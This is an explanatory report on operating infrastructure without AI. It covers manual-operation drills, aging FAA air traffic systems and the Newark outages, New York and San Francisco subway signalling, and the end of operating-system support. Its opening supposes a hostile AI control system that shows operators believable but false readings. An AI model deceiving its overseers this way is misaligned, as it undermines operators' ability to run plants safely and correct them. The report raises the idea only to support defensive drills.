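Drills for a tier meant to protect against hostile AI should also include false readings. CISA advises companies to practice contingency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. That is much harder than practicing with blank screens, because an operator knows to check the gauge on the tank when the screen is blank but may not when it shows a believable but false water level.

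### Proving 72 hours without AI

One proposal would have operators prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. It aims to ensure that staff have rehearsed the fallback, rather than just having it in a manual. The proposal is most detailed for chemical plants, where AI mostly advises operators or adjusts settings on top of older controls. In a few cases AI does more, as in a field test by Yokogawa and JSR in which a learned controller ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

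Under the proposal, a plant would set in advance the conditions for switching the AI off or limiting it to advice. These could include missing sensor data, unstable control, pressure approaching a safety limit, or an operator's judgment that something looks wrong. Operators could act on them without permission from a distant AI team. During a test, they would have to stabilize the plant within a set time, such as 30 minutes, and then keep it within its limits until the test ended. The plant would record their errors and the share of staff who had taken part. When the AI came back, it would at first only make suggestions, while people kept control and compared its choices with their own.

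Running such drills would be better than assuming that staff will "just switch to manual". A failed drill is especially useful because it can expose a missing procedure or a junior operator who has never run the equipment without the AI. When the US energy regulator and the body that sets grid reliability standards reviewed nine utilities, all nine had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout, but the reviewers still wrote 102 pages on ways to strengthen recovery plans, including checks that they would work in practice.

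The proposal fits chemical plants better than public utilities in one respect. If operators at a chemical plant lose control, independent safety systems can shut the process down, and the owner loses some production. If a water works shuts down, customers lose the service that the fallback is meant to protect. A water works test should therefore require operators to supply a set amount of safe water for the whole 72 hours, as well as keep the plant safe. Testing a live system also puts customers at some risk, so a utility might start with simulators, then try one pumping station, and only later the whole town.

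Passing the test would be weak evidence that a company could keep going for longer. A company could cover 30 substations for three days with 60 people working alternate 12-hour shifts, but it would need 126 people to continue at 40 hours a week each. It could also postpone maintenance and training for three days with no noticeable effect. Ukraine's hardest-hit companies had to keep going for months, and CI Fortify, the Australian guidance on isolating vital systems, calls for three months.

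The test says even less about spare parts. The owner of 400 control units, of which 2% fail each year, can expect eight failures a year. In 72 hours the expected number is

8 × 3/365 ≈ 0.07,

so there is about a 94% chance that nothing will fail. The staff could pass without repairing a single unit, and the owner would learn nothing about whether anyone still knew how. Thirty annual drills would add up to only 90 days of manual operation.

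Repeated drills build up some evidence. If an owner passed ten in a row, the formula used for missile tests would put the chance of passing another at 74% or more, with 95% confidence. But that assumes the plant and its people stay the same. Over ten years a third or more of the operators will have changed, so the latest drill is better evidence about the current staff than the nine before it.

Drills are still worth holding, because a plant that can't run for three days without AI won't run for thirty years without it. To learn whether the plant could last that long, an owner would have to test repairs as well as operation. During each drill, staff could remove a working controller and have the newest technician rebuild it from stored parts and drawings. Every few years, the owner could also order a small batch of relays from people who hadn't made the previous batch, and run them beside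 the old relays for a year or more. If the new relays behaved differently, engineers could look for the cause while the earlier makers were still around to help.

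## US air traffic control on aging equipment

Much of the equipment used to direct air traffic in the United States is decades old, and it runs around the clock. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which operates air traffic control, has no regular shutdown during which to change this equipment, whereas engineers at a nuclear plant can change its controls when it shuts down to refuel.

Radar locates each aircraft, and data lines carry the signals to a control center. There, computers that engineers call "automation" match each signal to a flight plan and show the aircraft on a screen as a labeled dot. The controller gives the pilot instructions by radio. Many controllers work far from the airports they serve, so if the lines fail, they cannot see the aircraft or speak to the pilots.

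The FAA can't shut this equipment down for a weekend, because the country has up to 50,000 flights a day and aircraft already in the air still have to land. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024) describes the disruption caused by even a short outage. On January 11, 2023, the system that sends safety notices to flight crews, which was more than 30 years old, stopped working. The FAA held all departures for about two hours while it fixed the fault. Airlines canceled more than 1,300 flights, and almost 10,000 others were late.

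### How the FAA rated its 138 systems

After that failure, the FAA graded each of its air traffic control systems from A, the worst, to E. Systems graded A had a serious shortage of spare parts, too little money for upkeep, and little or no money for updating the technology. Those graded B had a serious shortfall in the money or capability for upkeep. The FAA considered both groups unsustainable. Systems graded C had possible shortfalls but some money for updates, and the FAA considered them potentially unsustainable. Of the 138 systems, it rated 51 unsustainable and 54 potentially unsustainable. More than half of those 105 were critical to safe and efficient flying.

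A system can be rated "unsustainable" without being old or about to fail. Six of the 105 systems had been in service for more than 60 years, but one of the A-rated systems was only two years old. A non-AI tier built from new equipment could be rated A just as quickly if its owner didn't buy spares or budget for upkeep.

The FAA had trouble finding parts for 61 of the 105 systems and staff with the right knowledge for 62. Technicians kept one system going by taking spares apart for their components. Most of the staff experienced with another system had retired, and the few who remained could retire soon. Some technicians covered areas hundreds of miles across.

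GAO picked out 17 systems as especially worrying. The FAA planned to finish modernizing 13 of them between 2030 and 2035 and had no project under way for the other four. Long timelines are normal for the agency, which expected a sample of 11 major projects to take an average of 12 years and 8 months from start to finish. In that time, an owner of 400 control units, of which 2% fail each year, would see about 100 failures and would need about 118 spares to be 95% sure of having enough. The owner would therefore have to start the replacement while more than a hundred spares remained and the old system still seemed likely to last for years.

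FAA officials told GAO that they had enough backups to avoid a catastrophe. No aircraft collided during the later outages at Newark, but the backups didn't keep the airport running normally.

### Newark loses radar and radio

In July 2024 the FAA moved control of the airspace around Newark, one of New York's main airports, from Long Island to Philadelphia because the Long Island facility was chronically short of controllers. A facility on Long Island still processed the radar data and sent it to Philadelphia over copper lines, according to FLYING's *Newark Airport Suffers Another 90-Second Radar Outage*.

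On April 28, 2025, a copper wire burned out, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and the main data line failed. Bloomberg's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025) reports that an FAA official told senators the backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do". For 90 seconds, the controllers handling Newark flights had neither radar nor radio.

The effects lasted for weeks. The FAA slowed traffic to keep it safe, which delayed or canceled hundreds of flights. The Banner reports that five controllers took trauma leave. Their unit had only 22 fully certified controllers around that time, according to FAA (2025). At 3:55 a.m. on May 9, the screens went black for another 90 seconds. A line failed again that weekend, but a software update the FAA had installed by then kept the radar on, according to WHYY's *Software update keeps Newark airport radar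 online* (2025). The FAA ordered flight cuts at Newark later that month.

Brodsky (2026) reports in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* that the department's inspector general found no clear link between the move to Philadelphia and the two long outages. But telecommunications outages at the Philadelphia facility rose by 28% after the move. The project cost nearly $40 million in capital spending, and the inspector general expects staff costs to exceed $30 million.

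The move didn't solve the staffing problem either. The FAA offered some controllers up to $100,000 to relocate, but only seven volunteered. It eventually transferred 12, and six of them had retired or left Philadelphia by October 2025. The facility is now almost 50% below its staffing target, so the FAA still limits flights at Newark. Utilities that hope to pool scarce experts in a shared workshop should put it where the experts already live.

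Philadelphia had a much longer outage on September 21, 2026. A switch on the main line failed, and the FAA then discovered that railroad construction workers had cut the backup cable. Controllers had no radar or communications for hours. No commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. to 5:20 p.m., and airlines canceled more than 600 flights there (Funk, 2026, *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems*). The FAA had already been planning to replace the switch (Funk, 2026, *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights*), but the backup was already a fiber-optic line, which a construction crew can cut as easily as copper.

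The switch and the cable failed for unrelated reasons, so this was not a common-mode failure. Two independent lines should make such a coincidence very rare, but only if someone notices when one of them is broken. Suppose a backup line breaks once every five years on average, and staff repair it as soon as a check reveals the break. With one check a year, a break goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the backup is dead when needed is about

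0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

With weekly checks, it is about 0.2%. A non-AI tier would be a backup most of the time, so frequent checks might help it more than a second set of equipment would.

### Does upkeep crowd out renewal?

A common explanation for the FAA's aging equipment is that maintaining it uses up the money meant to replace it. NewsNation's *FAA has achieved 16% of air traffic upgrade goals* reports that roughly half of the $12.5 billion Congress approved for an overhaul had already been spent on "basic repairs". GAO counted 64 modernization projects at the end of 2023. Of these, 42 (66%) only refreshed, sustained or bought more of what the FAA already had, 18 (28%) would bring new systems or abilities, and four had no category. These are percentages of projects, not dollars, so a few large new systems could still have accounted for most of the spending.

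Both figures depend on what counts as upkeep. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told lawmakers at the hearing NewsNation covered that the agency would commit $6 billion by the end of the year to upgrading radar and telecommunications. That is 48% of $12.5 billion, so the "basic repairs" were probably this same work. Replacing an old radar with a new one is hardly a repair, even if it gives controllers no new abilities. In a non-AI tier under a functional freeze, renewal means installing new equipment that does the old job, so much of the work that seems to crowd out renewal at the FAA would count as renewal for such a tier.

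The FAA's record also suggests that money was not the main obstacle. In 2003 Congress set up an office to plan NextGen, a program to shift air traffic control from ground radar to satellite navigation and digital messages. The FAA had spent at least $14 billion on it by 2022, and the completion date had slipped from 2025 to at least 2030. The FAA blamed some of the delays on a flat budget, but GAO found that the program had generally received what the president's budget requested, about $1 billion a year. The causes GAO listed include complex software, unexpected requirements and too little involvement by the people affected. The estimated cost of an earlier plan, from 1982, rose from $10 billion to $36 billion by 1995.

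NextGen may have been underfunded even though it received what it asked for, since officials may have requested only what they expected to get. But if upkeep had been taking money from renewal, upkeep should have been well funded, and the FAA's own grades show that it wasn't. More likely, both were short of money, and the FAA also managed renewal badly.

### The replacement program

In May 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a faster overhaul called the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Congress appropriated $12.5 billion for it that July. According to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), the FAA plans to replace communication, surveillance, weather and training systems by December 2028, in phase 1. Phase 2 would replace the automation that tracks aircraft. It would cost about $10.2 billion, not including buildings, and has no start or finish date.

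The total cost is uncertain. Duffy put it at more than $31 billion in April 2026, Government Executive (2026) reports, and in September he was asking Congress for another $20 billion. By December, Bedford was backing a $50 billion overhaul, while lawmakers pointed out that the FAA had not yet spent the $12.5 billion, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). GAO found that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the program's lifetime cost. Its figures left out most of phase 1's operating costs, which the owner of a long-lived tier would most need to know.

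Peraton, a technology contractor, won a $1.5 billion contract to integrate the new systems. Eight months later, officials were reportedly frustrated with the company and considering giving it a smaller role (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reportedly Frustrated With ATC Overhaul Contractor*).

By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper wires with fiber in roughly a year, so it could finish well before the deadline. Radar replacement is much further behind. Aviation Week's *FAA Radar System Upgrade Schedule Slips Two Months* reports that only 1.6% of installations were complete in September 2026, because of supply problems, tariffs and damaged units. To meet its new date of September 2028, the FAA would have to complete about 4% of the installations every month. Such programs often start slowly because factories have to build the equipment first, but the slow start leaves little room for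 another delay.

The new system will also contain AI. *FAA awards software and AI contract* (Graham, 2026) reports that the FAA has hired Air Space Intelligence to supply software for its national command center, which manages the flow of traffic across the country. The command center doesn't steer individual aircraft, so controllers with radar and radio could still guide planes if the AI failed. But staff would have to plan the traffic without it, probably for fewer flights. The limits at Newark are an example of such a minimum service. To keep that option, the FAA would need to maintain the older planning tools and have staff practice with them after the new software arrives.

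### Changing equipment that has to keep running

The overhaul caused a much wider outage than either of Newark's 90-second failures. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, the FAA's network became unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that handle aircraft between airports. Duffy stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). It was the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

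Bedford told Congress that the trouble began when workers installed a new router on a flawed fiber line in El Dorado, Arkansas, which set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. L3Harris, the network's contractor and a supplier of the emulators at Canada's Darlington nuclear plant, blames two types of router that could not work together. In a public statement quoted by Hanson, the company did not name the types but said that a recent switch from copper to fiber on one circuit had made the problem worse. Bedford puts more of the blame on the installation and L3Harris more on the equipment, but both could be right.

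Both accounts support running old and new equipment in parallel, though neither is a good argument for keeping the copper, since a copper wire started the trouble at Newark. Engineers would install the new equipment beside the old, feed it the same data and compare the results, relying on the old equipment until the new had worked reliably on busy days and in bad weather. The two should share as little of the network as possible, so that a fault in the new equipment can't stop the old.

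Running old and new equipment in parallel takes extra people because technicians have to maintain the old equipment while they install and learn the new. The FAA's scheduling has made this harder. GAO found that the agency had 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule, so it was planning multiple installations at the same sites, generally without coordinating them to limit disruption to controllers.

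A water utility could plan the work more simply. If it had 20 pumping stations, ran old and new controllers side by side for three months at each, and could manage two stations at a time, the changeover would take 30 months. It would need extra technicians throughout, but it could use the old controllers from the first stations as spares for the rest.

Regular funding would make those technicians easier to keep. A safety review team that the FAA set up after the 2023 failure recommended changing the agency's budget process so that the FAA could renew equipment in repeated small steps, as private companies do. For example, the owner of 400 control units that last 20 years could replace 20 every year instead of all 400 at once. The manufacturer would have a small but steady order, and the technicians would install new units every year. The owner would always run several versions of the controller,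 each with its own spares and manuals, but a flaw in one version would be less likely to stop every unit.

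## Subway signals in New York and San Francisco

New York's subway runs around the clock, so engineers have to replace its signals while trains are using them. Most of the signals use relays, and some of the equipment dates from the 1930s. In San Francisco's main subway, a computer system from 1998 controls the trains, and staff load its software from floppy disks. Neither system uses machine learning, so either could be part of an infrastructure kept free of AI. But San Francisco is already replacing its computers, which are about a third as old as New York's oldest relays.

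### How relays keep trains apart

Signal engineers divide the track into blocks, which in New York can be more than 1,000 feet long. In the usual design, a power supply at one end of each block sends a weak current along one rail, through a relay at the other end and back along the other rail. This loop is called a track circuit. While the block is empty, the current magnetizes the relay's coil, which holds up a metal arm. The raised arm closes a contact that lights the green signal.

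When a train enters the block, its steel wheels and axles connect the two rails. Most of the current takes this easier path, and too little reaches the relay to hold up the arm. The arm drops, which switches off the green light and switches on the red. A metal stop also rises beside the track to trip the brakes of any train that passes the red signal. The relay also controls signals farther back, so there is always at least one block between trains.

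A broken wire, a cracked rail or a dead power supply cuts the current to the relay, just as a train does. The arm drops and the signal turns red, so most failures stop trains instead of letting them collide. The protection isn't perfect, because rust on the rails can insulate the wheels, and a relay contact could weld shut. To prevent welding, engineers commonly make one of the two contacts from carbon mixed with silver.

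### How New York keeps its relays working

The subway has about 15,000 blocks and 339,000 relays, according to the Regional Plan Association, a New York planning group. Manufacturers no longer make many of the parts. "This equipment is not supported at all by the railroad industry," Wynton Habersham, a senior subway official, told Business Insider. When something breaks, staff take a part from elsewhere in the system or turn to the machine shop of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway. Workers there rebuild broken components with newer parts and make whatever they can't buy. They have refurbished magnets from the 1930s to work like new ones.

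A shop like this needs steady work. If each relay lasted 100 years on average, about 3,390 would fail every year, or nine a day. That would keep several technicians busy, and apprentices could learn by rebuilding relays beside an experienced technician. New York has kept doing this work, whereas the makers of Fogbank lost their skill because production stopped. At the same failure rate, a water works with 40 relays would have one failure every two and a half years, so nobody there would learn the job through practice.

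The machine shop can't renew everything. At the West 4th Street control tower, the original cables still connect the levers, the relays and the equipment on the tracks. The cables have cloth insulation, and Habersham warned that even a small fire could destroy the tower's whole switching machine. *New Eighth Avenue Subway Signaling and Interlocking in New York City*, a 1932 trade article, reports that the line's original signals used 2,650 miles of wire. Technicians can rebuild a relay at a bench, but they have to replace the wiring in the tunnels.

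The old signals also delay many trains. Signal problems cause about a third of the subway's "major incidents", which delay 50 or more trains, according to Scienceline (2021). MTA's *Modernizing Signals* (2026) calls signals the leading cause of delays from failing equipment and infrastructure, and reports that 24% of the system is overdue for replacement. Running the system takes a lot of labor too. Staff at West 4th Street log train movements by hand and pull handles to set the switches and signals.

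This record reflects deferred maintenance as well as age. WNYC's *New York City's subways rely on aging, crumblin parts* (2025) reports that MTA officials blame breakdowns across the subway on decades of putting off maintenance. An owner who maintained relays on schedule might have fewer failures.

### What it costs to replace them

The MTA plans to put communications-based train control, or CBTC, on all 763 miles of its signaled track by 2050. Trains with CBTC send their positions by radio to computers, which calculate how far each train can safely go. CBTC lets trains run closer together than relays do, because relays show only that a train is somewhere in a block. The MTA reports that trains on lines with CBTC run 5% to 10% faster. These lines are also among the most reliable in the city.

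MTA's *20-Year Needs Assessment Appendix*, an inventory of the agency's equipment, listed only 52 miles as finished after about two decades of work. To meet the 2050 target, the MTA must average 25 to 30 miles a year. In November 2026, the agency's consultant reported that work on the Eighth Avenue line had fallen another 15 months behind (Khalifeh, 2026, *MTA falls further behind on $2B in upgrades to NYC subway signals*). The MTA's construction chief, Jamie Torres-Springer, mainly blamed software problems and a lack of time to test on the tracks. In 2025, officials had also blamed a shortage of engineers who understand signals.

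*Signal Problems* (Colon, 2026) reports that none of the new signals in the current projects will enter service before 2028. It also reports that the MTA considers data centers a threat to its plans to save money on the work, probably because they compete for the same electricians and equipment.

The price per mile depends on what it includes. Streetsblog NYC's *Not the Same Ol' MTA* (2025) reports that the MTA has cut installation costs from $50 million to $25 million a mile. But the agency has budgeted $5.4 billion for its next 75 miles, or $72 million a mile, because that also covers design and equipment on the trains. A project on the A and C lines will cost $1.9 billion for 42 miles of track, or about $45 million a mile, including work on the track itself, according to METRO Magazine's *New York MTA Launches Historic $1.9B Signal, Track Modernization Project* (2026). Paris signed a contract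 for one of its lines at $10.8 million a mile, according to City & State (2018), though that price may exclude work that New York includes.

Lower maintenance costs alone may not justify these prices. Spread over 50 years, $25 million a mile comes to $500,000 a mile each year, excluding interest and the cost of replacing the computers. The MTA calls the old signals "extremely expensive to maintain", but they would have to cost at least $500,000 a mile more each year to maintain than CBTC for the savings to cover the installation.

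The agency's forecast suggests that CBTC also needs a lot of maintenance. The inventory predicted that converting another 315 miles would reduce maintenance incidents across the system by 22%. If incidents on the old signals are spread evenly, a mile of CBTC would still have about half as many incidents as a mile of relays. The MTA has good reasons to replace the relays, but they have more to do with faster, more frequent and more reliable trains than with maintenance. Those gains matter less to the owner of a fallback that only has to provide a minimum service.

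### The backup that New York gave up

On its early CBTC projects, the MTA did roughly what Geer recommends and kept an older system as a backup, renewing the relay signals while it installed the computers so that trains could still run if the computers failed. Alex Armlovich of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told Streetsblog NYC that the MTA was reportedly the only organization in the world to do this.

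The MTA has now largely abandoned the practice, and its savings roughly indicate what such a backup costs. Streetsblog NYC attributes the halving of installation costs to two changes: removing the old signals and making contractors bear more of the risk. MTA (2026), the agency's construction plan, attributes a one-third cut in the cost per mile on the Fulton line to a design with little of the old trackside equipment. If that is right, the backup added about 50% to the cost of CBTC alone. Maintaining the backup was an additional expense.

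Armlovich called the old arrangement "hideously expensive and less reliable". That is fair for ordinary days, since two sets of equipment have more parts that can fail, but he gives little weight to the risk of an attack or a software flaw that disables the computers on several lines at once. The MTA judged the new signals reliable enough to run without the backup, and it is removing the old system completely from the G line.

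The L and 7 lines still have a human fallback, though nobody designed it as one. *MTA to begin 6-year project to upgrade signal tech* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that computers drive the trains but a union contract requires the MTA to keep an operator at the front. If the signals failed, operators could in principle drive slowly by sight, with far fewer trains running. Some transit groups want to remove the operators to save money.

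### San Francisco's floppy disks

Muni Metro, San Francisco's light rail network, runs partly on the streets, where operators drive by sight, and partly underground, where Automatic Train Control commands the trains, signals and switches. Every morning, staff load the system's software from 5¼-inch floppy disks, according to Trains' *San Francisco Muni to replace floppy-disk train control system* (2024). The city installed the system in 1998 and expected it to last 20 to 25 years, according to TechSpot. In 2024 Jeffrey Tumlin, then head of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), warned that the data on the disks could degrade and eventually cause a catastrophic failure.

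The disks are probably the easiest part to replace. The US Air Force fitted solid-state storage to its old nuclear command network and apparently kept the computer. San Francisco has harder problems with the rest of the system. The loop cables, which carry messages between the trains and the control computers, are slow, fragile and old, according to Tom's Hardware's *San Francisco will spend $212 million to bid 5.25-inch floppy disks goodbye*. Specialized parts are increasingly hard to buy, and the agency struggles to find the few programmers who still have the right skills.

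SFMTA finalized a $212 million contract with Hitachi Rail in January 2025 for a CBTC system that will cover the streets as well as the subway. The whole project will cost $700 million. According to SFMTA's *Train Control Upgrade Project (Phase 1)* (2025), a set of state funding documents, the agency planned to finish designing the first phase in November 2026 and start building it in June 2027. That phase covers only street track, so that engineers can fix problems before they start on the subway. They are due to finish the subway in February 2030, when the floppy-disk system would have run for about 32 years, at least seven more than intended. They are due to finish the whole network in 2034.

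Keeping the old system would not have saved much. In a study from 2019 and 2020, SFMTA estimated that CBTC would cost only about 10% more upfront than continuing to maintain the existing system. SFMTA cited the study while asking the state for $41 million, so it had an interest in making replacement look attractive, but maintaining the old computers would have been expensive even if the real difference was considerably larger.

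### Why relays have been easier to keep

New York's computers are aging much like San Francisco's. The L line was the first in the city to get CBTC. Its system will reach the end of its useful life in 2028, almost 25 years after installation, according to Gothamist's *NYC subway's modern train signals already due for upgrades* (2025). The MTA needs to replace the control computers and update the software, and may replace the radios on the trains, but the equipment on the tracks can stay. Relay equipment from the 1930s is still in use elsewhere in the subway.

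Many of New York's relays are also past their planned end-of-life dates, but how hard equipment is to keep running after that date matters more than the date itself. A good machine shop can make or rebuild a relay's coils, iron parts, springs and contacts, but it can't make a processor. The owner of an old computer therefore has to find spares or have someone build an emulator, as Canadian nuclear plants did for their PDP-11s.

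Even a machine shop needs the right materials. If it ran out of the carbon and silver mixture for the contacts and used plain silver instead, the contacts might eventually weld together and cause a signal to show green with a train in the block.

Relay faults are also easier to find than software faults. A technician can see a burnt contact and detect a broken coil with a cheap meter, and a signal that stays red shows roughly where to look. A software fault leaves no visible mark and may appear only when several events happen together. To fix it, a programmer needs the source code, the original tools and knowledge of an old language. But some relay faults are hard to trace too, such as a loose connection in thousands of miles of wire.

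A relay system has no software for a vendor to stop supporting. Its wiring determines when a signal turns green, so staff with an accurate diagram can check the rules and change them. But San Francisco will depend on Hitachi for its new system long after installation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the contract includes a further $114 million for support services once the project is complete, more than half the price of the system.

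These cases don't prove that relays always outlast computers. According to MTA's *CBTC* page, the MTA is one of the last transit agencies still using some of its components, so most others must have decided they were worth replacing. New York's relays may have survived mainly because replacing them was so slow and expensive.

The two systems also differ greatly in size. New York has hundreds of thousands of relays, enough to justify its own workshop, while San Francisco's computers controlled a subway only a few miles long. If a hundred cities had used the same computers, they could have shared programmers and spare parts, and the system might have been much easier to maintain.

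Relays also become harder to maintain as the job gets more complicated. A water works can start a pump with one or two, but New York's subway has about 23 for every block of track, and each one needs wiring, inspection and occasional repair.

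## Operating systems after the vendor stops support

Even a plant controlled by relays usually has some ordinary computers. At the water works, a PC in the control room might show the level in the tower, record alarms and hold the software engineers use to reprogram the controller. That PC needs an operating system, and few get security fixes for much more than ten years.

After end of support the PC keeps working, but the vendor no longer fixes its security flaws.

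### Why unchanged software becomes less safe

Software doesn't wear out, but attackers keep finding flaws in old programs, and vendors unintentionally help them. A new version of an operating system reuses much of the old version's code, so a fix for the new version can show attackers where to find the same flaw in the old one, which no longer gets fixes.

The digital certificates that PCs use to check their startup software for tampering also expire. Those that Microsoft issued in 2011 began to expire in June 2026. A PC that never receives the new certificates should still start, but it can't accept later fixes to its startup software.

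Replacement hardware may not work with an old operating system. If the PC's network card fails, the new card needs a driver, a program that lets the operating system use it. The card's maker may have written one only for current versions of Windows. An owner can avoid this by storing identical cards.

Some old software will fail on a known date. Many older systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970 and can't store a number larger than 2,147,483,647. They will reach that number on January 19, 2038, and some will then read the date as December 1901. Operators who plan to keep a computer unchanged past that date can test for failures by setting the clock forward on a spare one.

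### What the US Navy paid for Windows XP

Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and stopped issuing free fixes for it on April 8, 2014. The US Navy still had many XP machines, so it bought an agreement for "minimal vulnerability support" that started the same day, according to a Navy message published by MyNavy HR. In the same message, the Navy ordered a faster move to Windows 7.

A year later the Navy had to pay to keep using Windows XP. Benton's *Navy pays millions to keep using Windows XP* puts the price of the June 2015 contract at $9,149,000 for up to 100,000 machines, with options that could raise it to $30,842,980 by 2017. CIO's *The US Navy's warfare systems command just paid millions* adds that the machines ran either XP or other old Microsoft products, such as Office 2003, so fewer than 100,000 may have been running XP.

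The first payment covered support until July 12, 2016, and came to about $91 a machine. The options were worth another $21.7 million. If they covered one more year for the same number of machines, the price would have risen to about $217 each. A steep rise would make sense, because Microsoft wanted its customers to leave XP.

The Navy kept XP because other programs depended on it. A spokesman quoted by Fortune (2015) said the Navy needed XP support until it had modernized or phased out those programs. It had begun moving away from XP in 2013, and according to Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015), it had already "fully eradicated" XP from its main intranet. The remaining machines were presumably the hardest to change.

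Like the Air Force's repairs to Minuteman III, this contract was a temporary measure until a replacement was in place, in this case newer software, and its options extended no later than 2017. At $91 per PC, support for a water works with 40 PCs would cost only about $3,640 a year. But a vendor will keep engineers working on an old system only while enough customers pay for it, and most of those customers are trying to move off it.

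### WannaCry in Britain's hospitals

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry spread through more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking files and demanding a ransom. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), where local organizations called trusts run the hospitals. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the attack affected at least 80 of 236 trusts. It locked 34 of those trusts and 595 family doctors' practices out of devices.

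NHS England estimated that the WannaCry attack led its organizations to cancel about 19,000 appointments, including at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Nobody reported harm to a patient or paid the ransom. The attack could have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to switch WannaCry off that evening.

Most of the NHS devices infected by WannaCry in May 2017 ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Microsoft had released a fix in March, and the NHS's technology body had twice told trusts to install it. Windows XP, the unsupported system often blamed for the damage, ran on about 5% of the service's computers and medical equipment and accounted for a minority of the infections. End of support therefore did less damage than the failure to install available fixes. The owner of a non-AI tier could pay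 for support and still be exposed if nobody had time to test and install the updates.

XP was harder to deal with where it was built into medical equipment such as MRI scanners. Only the vendors could update these machines, and the NHS said the vendors' support was often poor. Hospitals could have protected the scanners by disconnecting them from the network, but staff would then have needed another way to get images to doctors elsewhere in the building. Microsoft was still able to repair XP and released a fix immediately after the attack, but it came too late for most users.

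Another 46 trusts reported disruption but not infection. Many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some had lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Staff went back to pen and paper. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never tested it locally, which supports CI Fortify's recommendation to run drills.

### Windows 10 and the long-term editions

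Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. Many older PCs can't officially run Windows 11, which requires a recent processor and a security chip, so their owners had to replace them, pay for fixes, or keep using them without fixes.

A small utility can now buy fixes without the special contract that XP required, but only for three years. Microsoft set the price for businesses at $61 a machine for the first year, doubling in each of the next two years to encourage them to move off the old system. Fixes until October 2028 therefore cost $427 a machine, or about $17,000 for the water works' 40 PCs.

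Microsoft also sells long-term editions of Windows, which get security fixes but no new features, for machines that rarely change, such as medical devices and industrial equipment. The standard 2021 long-term edition of Windows 10 gets fixes until January 2027, and the version for computers built into equipment gets them until January 2032. The Windows 11 version for built-in computers gets them until October 2034. For a non-AI tier, these editions are better than ordinary Windows plus paid fixes, because the owner knows the end date when buying and can plan the replacement.

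### Ten years of fixes for Linux

Linux is an operating system whose source code anyone can read and change, so its users can keep maintaining it after a vendor stops. In practice, few can do this alone. Volunteers and companies around the world contribute fixes to its core, the kernel. According to Iwamatsu's *A Decade of Stability*, they maintain selected versions for four to six years, while railways and power plants last 20 to 50 years.

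Manufacturers used to handle the end of vendor support by maintaining private copies of Linux, which the Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP) describes as expensive and insecure. Companies including Renesas, Siemens and Toshiba set up CIP in 2016, under the nonprofit Linux Foundation, to share the work. Members fund CIP and vote every two years on which kernel to adopt. CIP aims to support each adopted kernel for at least ten years.

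Most of this support is backporting. When someone fixes a flaw in the current kernel, CIP's engineers check whether the old kernel has it too. If it does, they adapt the fix to the older code, test it on real hardware and release it. They also add drivers for some new hardware, which helps owners whose original parts are no longer on sale.

Once the wider Linux community stops maintaining a version, CIP continues to maintain it, but only for some types of processor and the features its members use. A waterworks that relied on an unusual network card might therefore have a driver that nobody was fixing. To be sure of support, it would have to join CIP or buy equipment that closely resembles what the members use.

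CIP also depends heavily on the wider Linux community. Iwamatsu reports that CIP's engineers have reviewed tens of thousands of fixes but have themselves backported only about 100 to the community's long-term versions. If Linux developers lost interest, CIP's members would have to do much more of the work.

| Option | Fixes end |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Windows 10 | October 2025 |
| Windows 10 with paid extension for businesses | October 2028 |
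| Long-term Windows 10 for built-in computers | January 2032 |
| Long-term Windows 11 for built-in computers | October 2034 |
| CIP's newest kernel, Linux 6.12 | 2035 |

None of these options covers even ten years from now. An owner who installed Linux 6.12 in 2026 would get about nine years of fixes. If each later kernel also gave nine years, a tier meant to last until 2056 would need new kernels in 2035, 2044 and 2053. This is a functional freeze, and Linux suits it fairly well because its developers try hard not to break existing programs. The owner would still have to test the plant's software on each new kernel. The approach is also young, and CIP's first kernel won't complete its ten years of support until 2027.

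### AI finds flaws in code that nobody patches

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand searches of OpenBSD's code that found it also turned up several dozen other problems and cost less than $20,000 in total.

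Years of use reveal the faults that operators run into during normal work. But a security flaw may not appear until a computer receives a message that only an attacker would send, so it can go unnoticed for decades. This weakens one of the best arguments for a strict freeze, that people already know the old system's faults.

Some security experts question parts of Anthropic's account. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticizes the company for withholding details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the software maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

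Neither objection should reassure the owner of a frozen system. If other models are just as good, more attackers can find the flaws. If only half of the findings rated serious deserve that rating, thousands remain, and an attacker may need only one.

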